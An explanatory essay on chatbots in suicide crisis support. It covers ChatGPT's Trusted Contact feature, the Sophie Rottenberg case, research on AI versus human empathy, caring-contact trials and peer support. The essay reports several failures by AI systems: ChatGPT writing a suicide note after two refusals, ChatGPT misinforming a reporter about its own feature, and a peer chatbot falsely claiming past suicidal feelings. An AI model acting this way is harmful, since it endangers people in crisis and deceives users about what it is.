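In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional feature, Trusted Contact, to ChatGPT. The user names someone, who has to accept the role. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to contact the person themselves. A small team of trained staff then reviews the situation. If they see a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages the contact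 to check in, but leaves out what the user wrote.

The design answers some of the objections to emergency dispatch. The user consents in advance, chooses who will be alerted, and doesn't risk a visit from the police. But the trusted contact gets only a brief alert, possibly while asleep, and has to work out what to do. When a relative calls 988, a responder can help them decide whether to remove a gun, stay the night or drive to hospital. Keeping the details private protects the user but makes it harder for the contact to judge how urgent the danger is.

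The feature works only for people who turn it on. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee wrote that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague opened a new account on her phone, and the sign-up process didn't mention it either. When she asked about it directly, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. After Chatterjee insisted, it confirmed that the feature existed and that users had to switch it on in the settings.

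This was an informal test with one new account. The colleague also used ChatGPT by voice, where OpenAI says the feature isn't available yet, so the first answer was less wrong than it sounds. OpenAI says ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts. OpenAI also reports "good adoption" but has given no numbers. More telling, none of the existing users had heard of the feature from ChatGPT. People are best able to choose a contact before a crisis, when ChatGPT seems least likely to mention the feature.

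Experts and people who have been suicidal still see some value in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found it fairly simple to set up, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups her team held earlier in the year, members of peer support groups for suicidal people, who already had and valued human support, had asked for something similar that they could arrange while thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, points out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden and may not want to name anyone. Wilcox adds that a refusal from the chosen contact could cause distress, and that a user can switch to an account without the feature.

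Alerts could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Some do so because they expect privacy, and they may say less if they learn that staff may read their messages and contact a relative. The feature is optional so far, which reduces this risk but also limits how many people it can protect.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. She had moved in with her parents, who knew she was depressed and had helped her find a therapist, and she had a close friend. According to NPR, none of them knew she was suicidal.

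Months later the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used it mostly for everyday tasks such as recipes and job applications, but she had also given it a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and advised her to see a professional. It also explained how to make a safety plan and gave her the number of the crisis line, 988. It is unclear whether she contacted the line. ChatGPT twice refused to write her suicide note, but it wrote one the third time she asked.

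Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have wanted to understand why Rottenberg was unwilling to tell her therapist, but the chatbot did not explore this. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have confided in someone and might still be alive.

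Reiley may be right, but this case can't prove it. Many people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, whether or not they use a chatbot, and Rottenberg was hiding hers from a therapist who could have asked about them in person. Talking to ChatGPT may have relieved just enough pressure to keep her silent, or it may have been the only outlet she would have used. One death and the lawsuits brought by other families also can't show how often a chatbot keeps someone silent, and cases in which a chatbot persuades someone to wake a friend rarely make the news.

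The case shows that someone can tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and get much of the standard advice without anyone else finding out. A responder would also have kept what she said private unless the danger seemed imminent, but would have had to offer a follow-up call and could have sent help. The chatbot's writing of the note was a serious failure, whatever else might have happened. The case is weaker evidence about today's ChatGPT because OpenAI has since changed its safeguards.

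Trusted Contact arrived more than a year after Rottenberg's death. To use it, she would have had to choose someone she was hiding her thoughts from.

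## Whether it matters that the listener is human

ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg much of the advice a responder would have given, and it praised her courage. What a human listener would have added depends on whether AI can write words as caring as a person's, and whether the same words help as much when the reader knows that AI wrote them. Researchers have studied both questions, though mostly with people who had everyday problems.

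### Whose words seem more caring

Readers usually rate AI's written replies as more compassionate than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, then compared a reply from GPT-4 with a reply from a human. In two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten ordinary writers. In the other two, they came from five volunteer responders at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, a helpline organisation.

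Readers rated the AI replies as more compassionate in all four experiments. In the larger experiment with crisis responders, the AI replies scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale when readers weren't told who wrote each reply, and 0.38 points higher when they were. Readers who weren't told preferred the AI reply about 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who were.

This is a narrow test of what responders do. The raters were third parties reading replies to other people's stories, and half of the stories were happy. The responders had trained to help people by phone, but here they wrote a single reply to each story and could not ask questions. Ordinary writers' replies scored about as well as the responders', so a responder's training probably makes little difference to writing a sympathetic paragraph.

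In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Dartmouth College psychologist Mark Thornton attributes AI's high scores to averaging. He compares a language model to a crowd whose average guess beats most individual guesses. The model blends what many people have written to comfort one another, which makes its replies less clumsy than a typical person's.

### The same words from a different source

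To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only who readers believe wrote them. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies that did this, with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation of their own and got a reply written by AI, but the researchers told some of them that a human wrote it. Those people rated the reply as more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones.

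The difference was moderate. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports that one of the first studies, with 725 participants, found an effect size of 0.34 for empathy and 0.43 for a sense of shared warmth and trust. The replication, with 272 people and a newer model, found an effect of 0.47. Both groups still rated the reply above 8 out of 10 on average, so even people who knew it came from AI thought it was empathic.

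The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and less for those that showed understanding. That is a problem for chatbots in crisis work, where it is natural to write "I'm so sorry you're going through this." Similarly, most users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) thought the real difference between human and AI empathy was in resonating with someone and caring about them. One participant still found AI comforting because "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that it has empathy.

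Participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues were even willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply instead of getting one from a chatbot immediately, according to Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*. Waiting that long is possible for someone describing an ordinary upset, but not for someone who may attempt suicide that night.

Some experiments find that the label matters little. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, showed 641 people relationship advice from humans and GPT-4, with its source labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Readers rated the AI's advice higher (effect size 0.41). An AI label lowered the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which did not meet the study's threshold for significance. A second experiment with 500 people also found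 limited evidence of a bias against AI. These participants were judging advice to somebody else, and the source may matter more to people who have just described their own pain. However, the third-party readers in the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues also rated AI lower when they saw the label.

For a service that is honest about using AI, the net effect depends on both how much better the AI's replies are worded and how much the AI label lowers people's ratings of them. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* tested both effects with replies from doctors and ChatGPT. Readers scored ChatGPT's replies higher than doctors' replies, whichever author was named, and scored replies from either source higher when they were credited to a doctor. They gave the highest scores to ChatGPT replies they believed a doctor had written, which an honest service could not offer. In an experiment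 by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), which Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and people who received correctly labelled replies to their own problems felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

### Fear of being judged

Defenders of AI support argue that shame keeps people from talking to humans, and that a listener who cannot think badly of them removes this obstacle. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It reports six experiments with 3,341 employed Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it, and heard a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same recording, but its supposed source varied. A third experiment used live replies to people's real encounters. The table gives average scores from 1 to 5, where higher means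 more fear or anxiety.

| Situation | Human helper | Fear of judgment (AI / human) | Anxiety (AI / human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, 600 people | Coworker | 3.00 / 3.45 | 3.19 / 3.73 |
| Imagined, 1,099 people (some heard from a coworker) | Hotline worker | 2.80 / 3.12 | 3.26 / 3.50 |
| Real, 448 people | Another participant | 1.39 / 1.74 | No significant difference |

In the hotline comparison, which is the closest to a crisis line, people feared judgment less and felt calmer when they believed the message came from AI, even though the words were identical. This does not necessarily contradict Rubin and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. A person may find a human's sympathy warmer and still worry about what that human thinks of them.

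The live experiment is less encouraging for AI. Participants feared judgment less with AI, and those who feared it less tended to be less anxious and stressed, but the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, stress or negative mood. Raveendhran and Foulk had not expected a direct difference, because the quality of live replies varies. Lower fear may have helped, but something else about the AI's replies may have offset the benefit. Participants also rated their fear at the same time as their anxiety and stress, so the link may exist only because anxious people report more fear of everything.

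The researchers also found no significant difference in how much distress participants expressed to AI and to humans, measured by counting words for sadness, anger and anxiety. But a rude neighbour is easier to talk about than a suicide plan, so shame could matter far more in a crisis. When Ajmani and colleagues asked people about using AI in a mental health crisis, about a third said they had feared that other people would judge them.

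Some of that fear may be mistaken. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found that people expected an AI to be less judgmental than a human stranger, by 1.32 points. Some participants then texted with a stranger for five minutes about a recent emotional experience, and their rating of human listeners rose by 1.23 points, nearly the size of the original gap. One conversation can apparently correct much of the fear, but the person has to start it while still afraid.

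### What people choose

People's preferences depend a good deal on the human alternative. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, then saw one from that source. Across four studies, they chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI replies as more empathic, including in a study where people described situations from their own lives.

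AI's lead in empathy shrank when the human replies were better. In one study, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and AI led by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. In another, crisis responders and other selected writers wrote them, and AI led by 0.18 points. In that study, AI also had no reliable advantage in how connected people felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed.

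Shi and colleagues found the opposite preference, with 63% to 76% of participants choosing to share an emotional experience with AI rather than a human stranger. This is probably because the choice led to a live conversation, where a stranger's judgment is harder to ignore than in a single written reply.

The researchers then randomly assigned 944 people (after exclusions) to a partner, regardless of what they had asked for. People who chose AI and were assigned it rated the conversation better than people who talked to a human. Those who wanted a human but were assigned AI rated the empathy about the same as people who talked to a human, and were slightly more satisfied. Another model rated the AI's replies as equally empathic in both AI groups, so the difference between those groups lay in how people received the replies.

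For a crisis line, this suggests that offering a chatbot to people who want one is quite different from imposing it on everyone. But even reluctant users did no worse with AI than with human listeners. Those listeners were other paid participants with no crisis training, so a trained responder might have done better.

### What happens over weeks

Talking to AI for five minutes also made people more likely to choose it for a future emotional conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% said they would, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. In a follow-up study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues assigned 981 people to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The table shows the share who would choose each source to discuss personal issues. People could choose both.

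| Conversations | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People's preferences changed when they talked to ChatGPT about personal matters, but hardly changed when they merely used it. The change was larger for people who disclosed problems and feelings or whose chatbot expressed empathy more often. Most participants still wanted a human at the end of the study. These are stated preferences, not records of whom people turned to, and only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled stayed in the analysis. But if similar shifts carried over into behaviour, a person who had spent months confiding in a chatbot might be less inclined to call a crisis line when they needed one.

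Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another new student, chat with a supportive AI called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about nine per cent.

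The other study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), compared 306 people who gave up AI chatbots for two weeks with 319 who did not. Those who gave them up became less lonely and spent more time with others.

Both results favour human company, but they don't show that a crisis responder would have the same effect. A fellow student might live in the next building and become a friend, whereas a responder is usually anonymous and the caller may never speak to them again.

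### Loneliness, burden and a listener's time

The case for a human listener may be stronger when someone is suicidal. In *Why People Die by Suicide* (2005), Thomas Joiner, the psychologist whose team studied how responders ask about risk, proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide. According to the theory, people come to want suicide when they feel that they don't belong with anyone and also believe that they are a burden on others. To act on that desire, they must also have become capable of it, for instance by losing some of the normal fear of pain and death.

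*The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Chu et al., 2017) pooled 122 samples from a decade of research. People who felt both alone and like a burden to others reported more suicidal thoughts, as the theory predicts. But the effects were modest, and other combinations of the same factors were about as predictive.

If the theory is broadly right, a listener's time could help in a way that wording alone does not. A volunteer who stays on the phone for an hour at night gives up time they could have spent sleeping. To a caller who feels worthless, that is some evidence that another person thinks they are worth the trouble, and that they can still connect with someone. A chatbot's attention is not evidence of this kind, because the chatbot gives up nothing to provide it and anyone who opens the app gets it. The researcher Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot lacks "that sense of being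 known by another person".

This is an inference from the theory, and the feeling of being a burden can also work against human help. About a quarter of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' study had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden anyone. A caller who hears a tired responder might conclude that they are imposing again. A chatbot avoids that problem but doesn't change the caller's belief that they are a burden, whereas a responder who plainly wants to stay on the line might weaken it.

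The experiments by Wenger and colleagues partly support the argument. Replies that seemed to take more effort made people feel more heard, and in two of the studies effort mattered more when the writer was human. But participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. They may have judged effort by length and detail, or answered as if the AI were a person. Either way, a responder's time may not help much if the texter can't see it. A texter who gets two short lines from a volunteer handling several chats could easily feel less valued than one who gets a full paragraph from a chatbot.

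### Letters after leaving hospital

The best test of whether being remembered helps comes from caring contacts, which are short, friendly messages that ask for nothing in return. Jerome Motto, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, began sending them to former patients around 1970. His trial, reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001), covered 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidality and had refused or dropped out of further treatment. About half received letters over five years, monthly at first and then less often. A typical letter said that the staff hoped things were going well and would be glad to hear from the patient.

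In the first two years, about 1.8% of those who got letters died by suicide, compared with 3.5% of the others. The difference was statistically significant but was based on only 23 deaths, and it faded in later years. Still, few suicide prevention trials have shown any effect on deaths, and this one involved little more than mailing short typed notes.

Later trials gave mixed results. *Postcards from the EDge Project* (Carter and colleagues, 2005) tested sending eight postcards over a year to people in Australia who had poisoned themselves. Similar proportions of people poisoned themselves again with and without postcards (15.1% and 17.3%), but the postcard group had roughly half as many repeat episodes. A New Zealand trial by Beautrais and colleagues (2010) found no effect of postcards after adjustment for earlier self-harm.

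Comtois and colleagues (2019) tested text messages in a trial of 658 suicidal American soldiers and Marines. The texts had no detectable effect on the two main outcomes, current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to hospital care or evacuation. On a secondary measure, 9% of those who got texts attempted suicide during the following year, compared with 15% of those who did not. The difference is large, but secondary results are more likely to arise by chance, and nearly a third of the participants had no data on suicide attempts.

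Pooling the trials clarifies the evidence only a little. *Letters, Green Cards, Telephone Calls and Postcards* (Milner et al., 2015) combined 12 trials of brief contact, including phone calls. It found about a third fewer repeat episodes of self-harm per person, but no clear fall in the number of people who harmed themselves again or died. *Caring Contacts for Suicide Prevention* (Skopp et al., 2023) found fewer suicide attempts after one year, but also no clear effect on deaths.

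Caring contacts probably reduce some suicidal behaviour, even though the messages are too short to teach skills or solve problems. People may benefit from knowing that somebody has them in mind. But the messages might also work by reminding people that help exists, which an automated message could do just as well. Many of the later messages were standard texts that took staff little time, so if they did help, a small sign of human interest may be enough. The trials compared messages with no messages, so they did not test whether the human source matters. To find out, researchers would have to send the same message to some people in a clinician's name and to others in an AI's name.

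### Whether empathy needs feeling

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about whether AI can offer empathy at all. Anat Perry, a psychologist who worked with Rubin on the labelling studies, argued in *AI Will Never Convey the Essence of Human Empathy* (2023) that empathy is valuable partly because people have limited time and emotional energy, so those who choose to give them to us show that we matter to them. In her view, AI can't show this because it makes no such choice.

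Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2022) argue in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* that a doctor who is moved by a patient's distress notices things a detached observer would miss, and that the feeling guides what the doctor asks next. They argue that AI might identify the emotion correctly but could not be moved by it.

*In Praise of Empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues the opposite, focusing on what the person in distress gets from the exchange. If they feel understood and comforted, it may not matter much that the AI feels nothing. AI also doesn't tire, and it is available to people whom others neglect.

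Much of this dispute is about how the recipient responds, which can be tested. If people are less comforted by words they know came from AI, the source matters even by Inzlicht's standard. If people can't tell an effortful reply from a long one, they will often miss the signal Perry describes. The argument by Montemayor and colleagues can also be partly tested, because a responder who is emotionally moved should ask better questions. Monitoring studies of crisis lines offer little support for this, since human responders often failed to ask the most important questions.

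A high standard for empathy would also exclude some human help. A volunteer at the end of a long shift may say the right things and feel very little. Perry could reply that the volunteer still chose to be there, but this doesn't help Montemayor and colleagues, whose argument depends on the feeling itself. Desmond Ong, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, tells the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds relationships they can rely on later. This applies to friends, but much less to an anonymous line where a different person answers each time.

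Experiments can't settle whether comfort from something that doesn't care is worth less even when it feels the same. Some people would mind discovering that the listener who got them through the night was a machine, and others would only be glad to have got through it. The two sides disagree less about practice than about principle. Inzlicht and Perry co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026), a review which concludes that AI's wording scores higher, that labelling it as AI lowers the score, and that people still tend to prefer human empathy. Inzlicht also says in the University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* that AI "should never replace the human touch entirely".

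### Human messages drafted by AI

A service can keep the human listener and use AI to help word the messages. Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this with 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, an online support network. Half could use a tool that suggested more empathic wording as they wrote. An automated measure rated the replies written with the tool as 19.6% more empathic overall, and 38.9% more among supporters who said they found it hard to give support. TalkLife users who compared the replies preferred those written with AI 47% of the time and those written without it 37% of the time. For safety, the experiment took place outside the live network, so nobody in distress received the replies.

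Koko, a nonprofit that ran peer support through messaging apps, tried something similar with real users. In January 2023 its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that volunteers had used GPT-3 to help write about 30,000 messages to some 4,000 people. Recipients rated these messages higher than those written by people alone, and response times halved. Koko still dropped the feature, and Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

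The announcement caused an outcry over consent. Morris replied that the messages had told recipients a bot was involved, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they stopped working once people found out. Koko published no data that would resolve this, so its experience is better evidence of how such a test can damage trust than of what recipients felt.

The later experiments support the worry behind Morris's remark. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it as less empathic and supportive, even though nobody had prompted the suspicion. Zhao found no significant effect in the smaller replication and suggests that people may be growing more tolerant of AI help when the message still comes from a human. People could also become suspicious of messages written without AI. A texter who knows that a crisis line uses AI drafting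 can't tell whether the volunteer wrote "I'm really glad you told me" or accepted a suggestion.

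## Lived experience and the volunteers who offer it

Peer supporters tell people that they have been suicidal, ill or addicted themselves and are better now. AI can suggest comforting words to a volunteer, but it has no such experience to share. How much callers would lose without peer supporters depends on whether it helps to hear about recovery from someone who has been through it.

### What peers say they add

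In *Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention*, Smith, Giugni and colleagues (2026) distinguish peer work from other support by its deliberate use of self-disclosure. A peer supporter's story is meant to give hope, because the person telling it is proof that recovery is possible. A therapist can say that most people get better, but one participant in an American trial said that "to know someone who it actually did get better for is really nice".

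Peer supporters also know mental health services from the user's side. Someone who has been a patient can tell a caller what the first night on a ward is like, which a doctor may never have had reason to think about.

Peer supporters aim for a relationship between equals, in which both people give and receive help. *From Social Network to Peer Support Network* traces this idea to groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous. Such a relationship is harder to achieve on a crisis line, where the two people may speak only once and the person answering may have to send the police.

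PREVAIL, an American programme that researchers are also testing in Britain's National Health Service, gives peer supporters a way to fit their own story into a conversation. *Study protocol for an adaptive, multi-arm, multi-stage (MAMS) randomised controlled trial* describes four steps. The peer supporter asks permission to discuss a topic (Invite), finds out what the person has already tried (Learn), offers suggestions from experience (Share) and encourages the person to act (Motivate).

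In an invented example, a man rings a warmline two weeks after leaving a psychiatric hospital and says he dreads the evenings. The peer supporter asks whether he would like to talk about them, and then what he has tried. He says he has tried leaving the television on and going to bed at eight, but he lies awake. She tells him that after her own time in hospital she couldn't bear her flat after dark, so she ate supper at her sister's for two months, and that she now enjoys her evenings. Then she asks whether anyone might have him round this week, and he decides to text his brother.

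Her story is short, comes after she has listened, and brings the conversation back to him. If she had told it at length, he might have felt he now had to look after her.

### What the trials show

*The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health* (Cooper, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary of the evidence. It is an umbrella review (a review of reviews) covering 35 reviews and 426 studies, mostly of paid peer supporters. The table shows how many of the reviews that pooled trials found a significant benefit, either when the support ended or later.

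| Outcome | Reviews that found a benefit | Effect size where they did |
|---|---|---|
| Depression around childbirth | 2 of 2 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| Depression in other groups | 1 of 3, and only at six months | 0.17 |
| Self-reported recovery | 5 of 7 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Hope | 4 of 7 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Empowerment | 4 of 7 | 0.19 to 0.46 |

Most of these effects are small. The benefits are more consistent for hope, recovery and empowerment than for symptoms, except for depression around childbirth. This pattern fits what peer supporters say they offer.

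However, Cooper and colleagues rated 34 of the 35 reviews as low or critically low in quality. The only high-quality review, of people with schizophrenia and similar illnesses, found no clear effect on recovery or hope. The reviews are also less independent than they appear in the table, because about 30% of the studies are in more than one review. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials of peer support* (2014) warns that reporting bias, the tendency to publish favourable results more readily than others, could explain the gains in hope and recovery.

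Online peer support is closer to what a text line offers, and the evidence for it is somewhat better. *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies with 5,825 participants. Peer support reduced anxiety (effect size 0.47) and depression (0.28) and improved personal recovery (0.23). Thirteen of the studies had a high risk of bias, but leaving them out hardly changed the results for anxiety and depression. Only five studies reported on safety, and they recorded harms that included suicide attempts or self-injury.

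The online studies compared peer support with usual care (sometimes with booklets or websites added), a waiting list or nothing, so they can't show whether the benefit came from the peer's lived experience or from the attention of a friendly person. Some studies in the umbrella review used a comparable standard treatment, but that treatment can differ from peer support in more than who provides it. To isolate the effect of lived experience, researchers would have to compare peer supporters with equally trained people who don't share the experience. Cooper and colleagues cite one review that comes closer, pooling two trials of peers working in professional roles. Satisfaction with treatment did not clearly differ, but with only 213 participants the trials could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

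### Peer support for people who are suicidal

PREVAIL was also tested in a large randomised trial, which Pfeiffer, Abraham and colleagues (2025) report in *Peer Support Intervention for Suicide Prevention Among High-Risk Adults in Michigan*. They recruited 455 adult psychiatric inpatients who had suicidal thoughts or had recently attempted suicide. All got usual care and a follow-up contact within three days of leaving hospital. About half were also offered three months of one-to-one support from a peer who had been suicidal. Participants in this group chose their peer from short autobiographies, and most pairs met about once a week.

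Over six months, 24 of 161 people in the peer group (14.9%) attempted suicide, compared with 28 of 163 in the other group (17.2%). Suicidal thoughts fell steeply in both groups, by about the same amount. The groups also did not differ significantly in how hopeful people were, how much they felt they belonged or how much they felt like a burden.

The trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit from peer support. The paper gives an adjusted odds ratio of 1.00 for suicide attempts, with a confidence interval of 0.91 to 1.09, which seems too narrow for so few attempts. The raw counts give an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5, so peer support might have halved the odds of an attempt or increased them by half. Nearly four in ten participants also missed the six-month assessment.

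In later interviews, 64 of 132 participants said their peer had reduced their suicidal thoughts or made an attempt less likely, and none said the opposite. But people in the comparison group, who had no peer, improved about as much, so these answers are not good evidence that the programme worked. The Lifeline callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed might also have improved about as much without their calls.

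Three participants left the programme after negative encounters with a peer, and one person partly blamed a serious suicide attempt on the support ending. Two people in the peer group died by suicide, but both had met their peer only once, in hospital, and had not responded to later contact. Their deaths are therefore weak evidence that peer support does harm.

Outside hospitals, the evidence is thinner. *Non-clinical interventions and services for individuals with suicide distress or crisis* (Petrunoff, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) is a review from Australia's Sax Institute, written for the New South Wales health ministry, which funds peer-led "Safe Havens" for people in suicidal distress. It found 15 studies published since 2019. None was a randomised trial, and eight had no comparison group. Most tested something other than peer support, such as crisis lines, self-help websites or social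 media campaigns.

Two of the programmes that did use people with relevant experience had small benefits. An online campaign with videos of people who had been suicidal slightly reduced viewers' distress. In a programme for Australian energy workers, led by people who had worked in the industry, average wellbeing rose from 3.82 to 3.86 out of 5. Petrunoff and colleagues conclude that there is a "dearth of evidence", though they think peers or a "trusted insider" may make services more effective. Such an insider may share a job or a culture with participants rather than a history of illness.

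Smith and colleagues reviewed 59 papers on peer-led support for distress and suicidal crises. People who used these programmes mostly liked them and reported better mood and coping, but the training sometimes conflicted with the principles of peer work.

### Studies of warmlines

*2021 National Warmline Survey* (Dalgin, Trachtman and colleagues, 2024) reports that peer supporters on American warmlines learn to listen with empathy and to talk about their own recovery. *Why Warmlines Matter*, a page on a site that promotes warmlines, describes a study that followed 92 callers from 2011 to 2013. Their emergency-room visits fell by 44% and their use of crisis hotlines by 25%, while their visits to primary care tripled.

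Those are large changes, and fewer hospital visits would matter a great deal to callers. But the page reports no comparison group, so some of the change may have happened anyway as callers' bad periods ended.

Surveys after calls have a different weakness, which is that many callers don't answer them. *Reducing the Harms of Nonclinical Psychedelics Use Through a Peer-Support Telephone Helpline* reports on a line for people who need support during or after a psychedelic experience. The line sent surveys to 4,047 callers, and 848 responded. Of those, 106 (12.5%) said they might otherwise have called 911. If none of the callers who didn't respond would have called 911, the share among everyone surveyed would be 2.6%.

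The evidence suggests that peer support probably gives some people more hope, but it doesn't show that peers prevent suicide attempts or that warmlines keep people out of hospital. If a chatbot replaced a warmline's peers, the measurable loss might be small. Some callers would still lose something they value, since nearly half of those interviewed in the PREVAIL trial believed their peer had made them safer.

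### Why a chatbot can't honestly say it

A chatbot could do part of a peer supporter's work without deceiving anyone. It can explain how a psychiatric ward works, drawing on far more accounts than any one former patient could give, and it can truthfully say that many people recover. But it can't truthfully say "I was suicidal and I got better", because it has no such past. There is less doubt about this than about whether a chatbot can mean "I'm so sorry", which is a philosophical question.

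In Rutgers' *Keeping the “Human” in Human Services*, Margaret Swarbrick distinguishes human peer supporters who use AI from chatbots that act as peers. Swarbrick, who has written a policy paper on AI and peer support with Nev Jones, sees a place for AI in tasks such as finding a food pantry or preparing material for a group meeting, but argues that human connection is what makes peer support work.

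Researchers in South Korea tested a chatbot that acts as a peer (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, *Collective Voice*, 2025). They recruited 26 women with eating disorders, some diagnosed by a clinician and others self-identified. Each woman used two chatbots for ten days apiece, in random order. RecoveryTeller presented itself as someone who had fully recovered from an eating disorder, and typically told a short story about its recovery before giving advice. WellnessBot gave similar support as an ordinary mentor. Both ran on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. The table shows how many women rated each chatbot higher.

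| | "Recovered" chatbot | Ordinary mentor | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Willingness to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Information | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Overall preference | 9 | 13 | 4 |

The women felt closer to the chatbot with the invented past, but more of them preferred the one without it. Several valued the stories for comfort and the ordinary mentor for practical advice. One trusted RecoveryTeller less because it kept saying it had been through exactly what she had. Another felt deprived when it said it had recovered and she had not, a reaction that human peers can also provoke.

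### Whether a disclosed fiction could help

The researchers had told the women beforehand that the chatbot's experiences were simulated, but many still assumed it was passing on real people's experiences. One thought its makers had built it by collecting data from people with eating disorders, and said this made her feel less alone. The researchers had no vetted collection of recovery stories. GPT-4 had presumably learned from some real accounts, but nobody could trace a particular story to a person who had lived it.

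Another participant told RecoveryTeller that she often wanted to die, and asked whether it had ever felt that way. It replied that it had gone through such feelings "a lot". She answered, "Oh, you went through that too!" A single warning at the start of a study may not be enough to stop a lonely person from believing such a reply.

A story could still help people who know it is invented. People take comfort from characters in novels, and one participant said the chatbot's story made her think she might recover too, although she knew it was "technically a chatbot". Fiction can show someone that a relapse need not end a recovery. But it isn't evidence that anyone has recovered, which a person needs if they doubt that recovery is possible. If they find comfort in the story and then remember that nobody lived it, they could end up with less hope than before.

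The study doesn't show how much this matters, because it did not test whether either chatbot reduced symptoms and it included no human peer. A stronger bond could also make bad advice more persuasive. In *Private Yet Social* (2024), an earlier study of WellnessBot, participants missed harmful replies partly because they trusted the chatbot so much.

A more honest design would have the chatbot pass on true stories from people who had agreed to share them, and say whose they were. Choi and colleagues suggest basing future versions on stories selected by clinicians. Callers would get real proof of recovery, but not a relationship with the person who provided it. Researchers could test whether the truth of a story matters by giving all participants the same one, telling some that it was real and others that it was invented, and comparing how hopeful they felt afterwards.

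### What the work gives and what it costs

Choi and colleagues built RecoveryTeller partly because the work can harm human mentors. They cite an eating disorder programme in which many mentors' symptoms increased during or after the programme, even though they had been in recovery for over a year. Mentors can also become too involved in other people's struggles and find it hard to end a mentorship that has come to feel like a friendship. A chatbot has an advantage here because it has no symptoms that the work could worsen.

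Many peer supporters also benefit from the work. *Peer-supported Open Dialogue* lists greater confidence and self-esteem, more social contact and professional development. It also reports poor pay, emotional stress and the difficulty of being both a colleague of the staff and someone with a history of illness. Cooper and colleagues also report unclear roles and negative attitudes from other staff.

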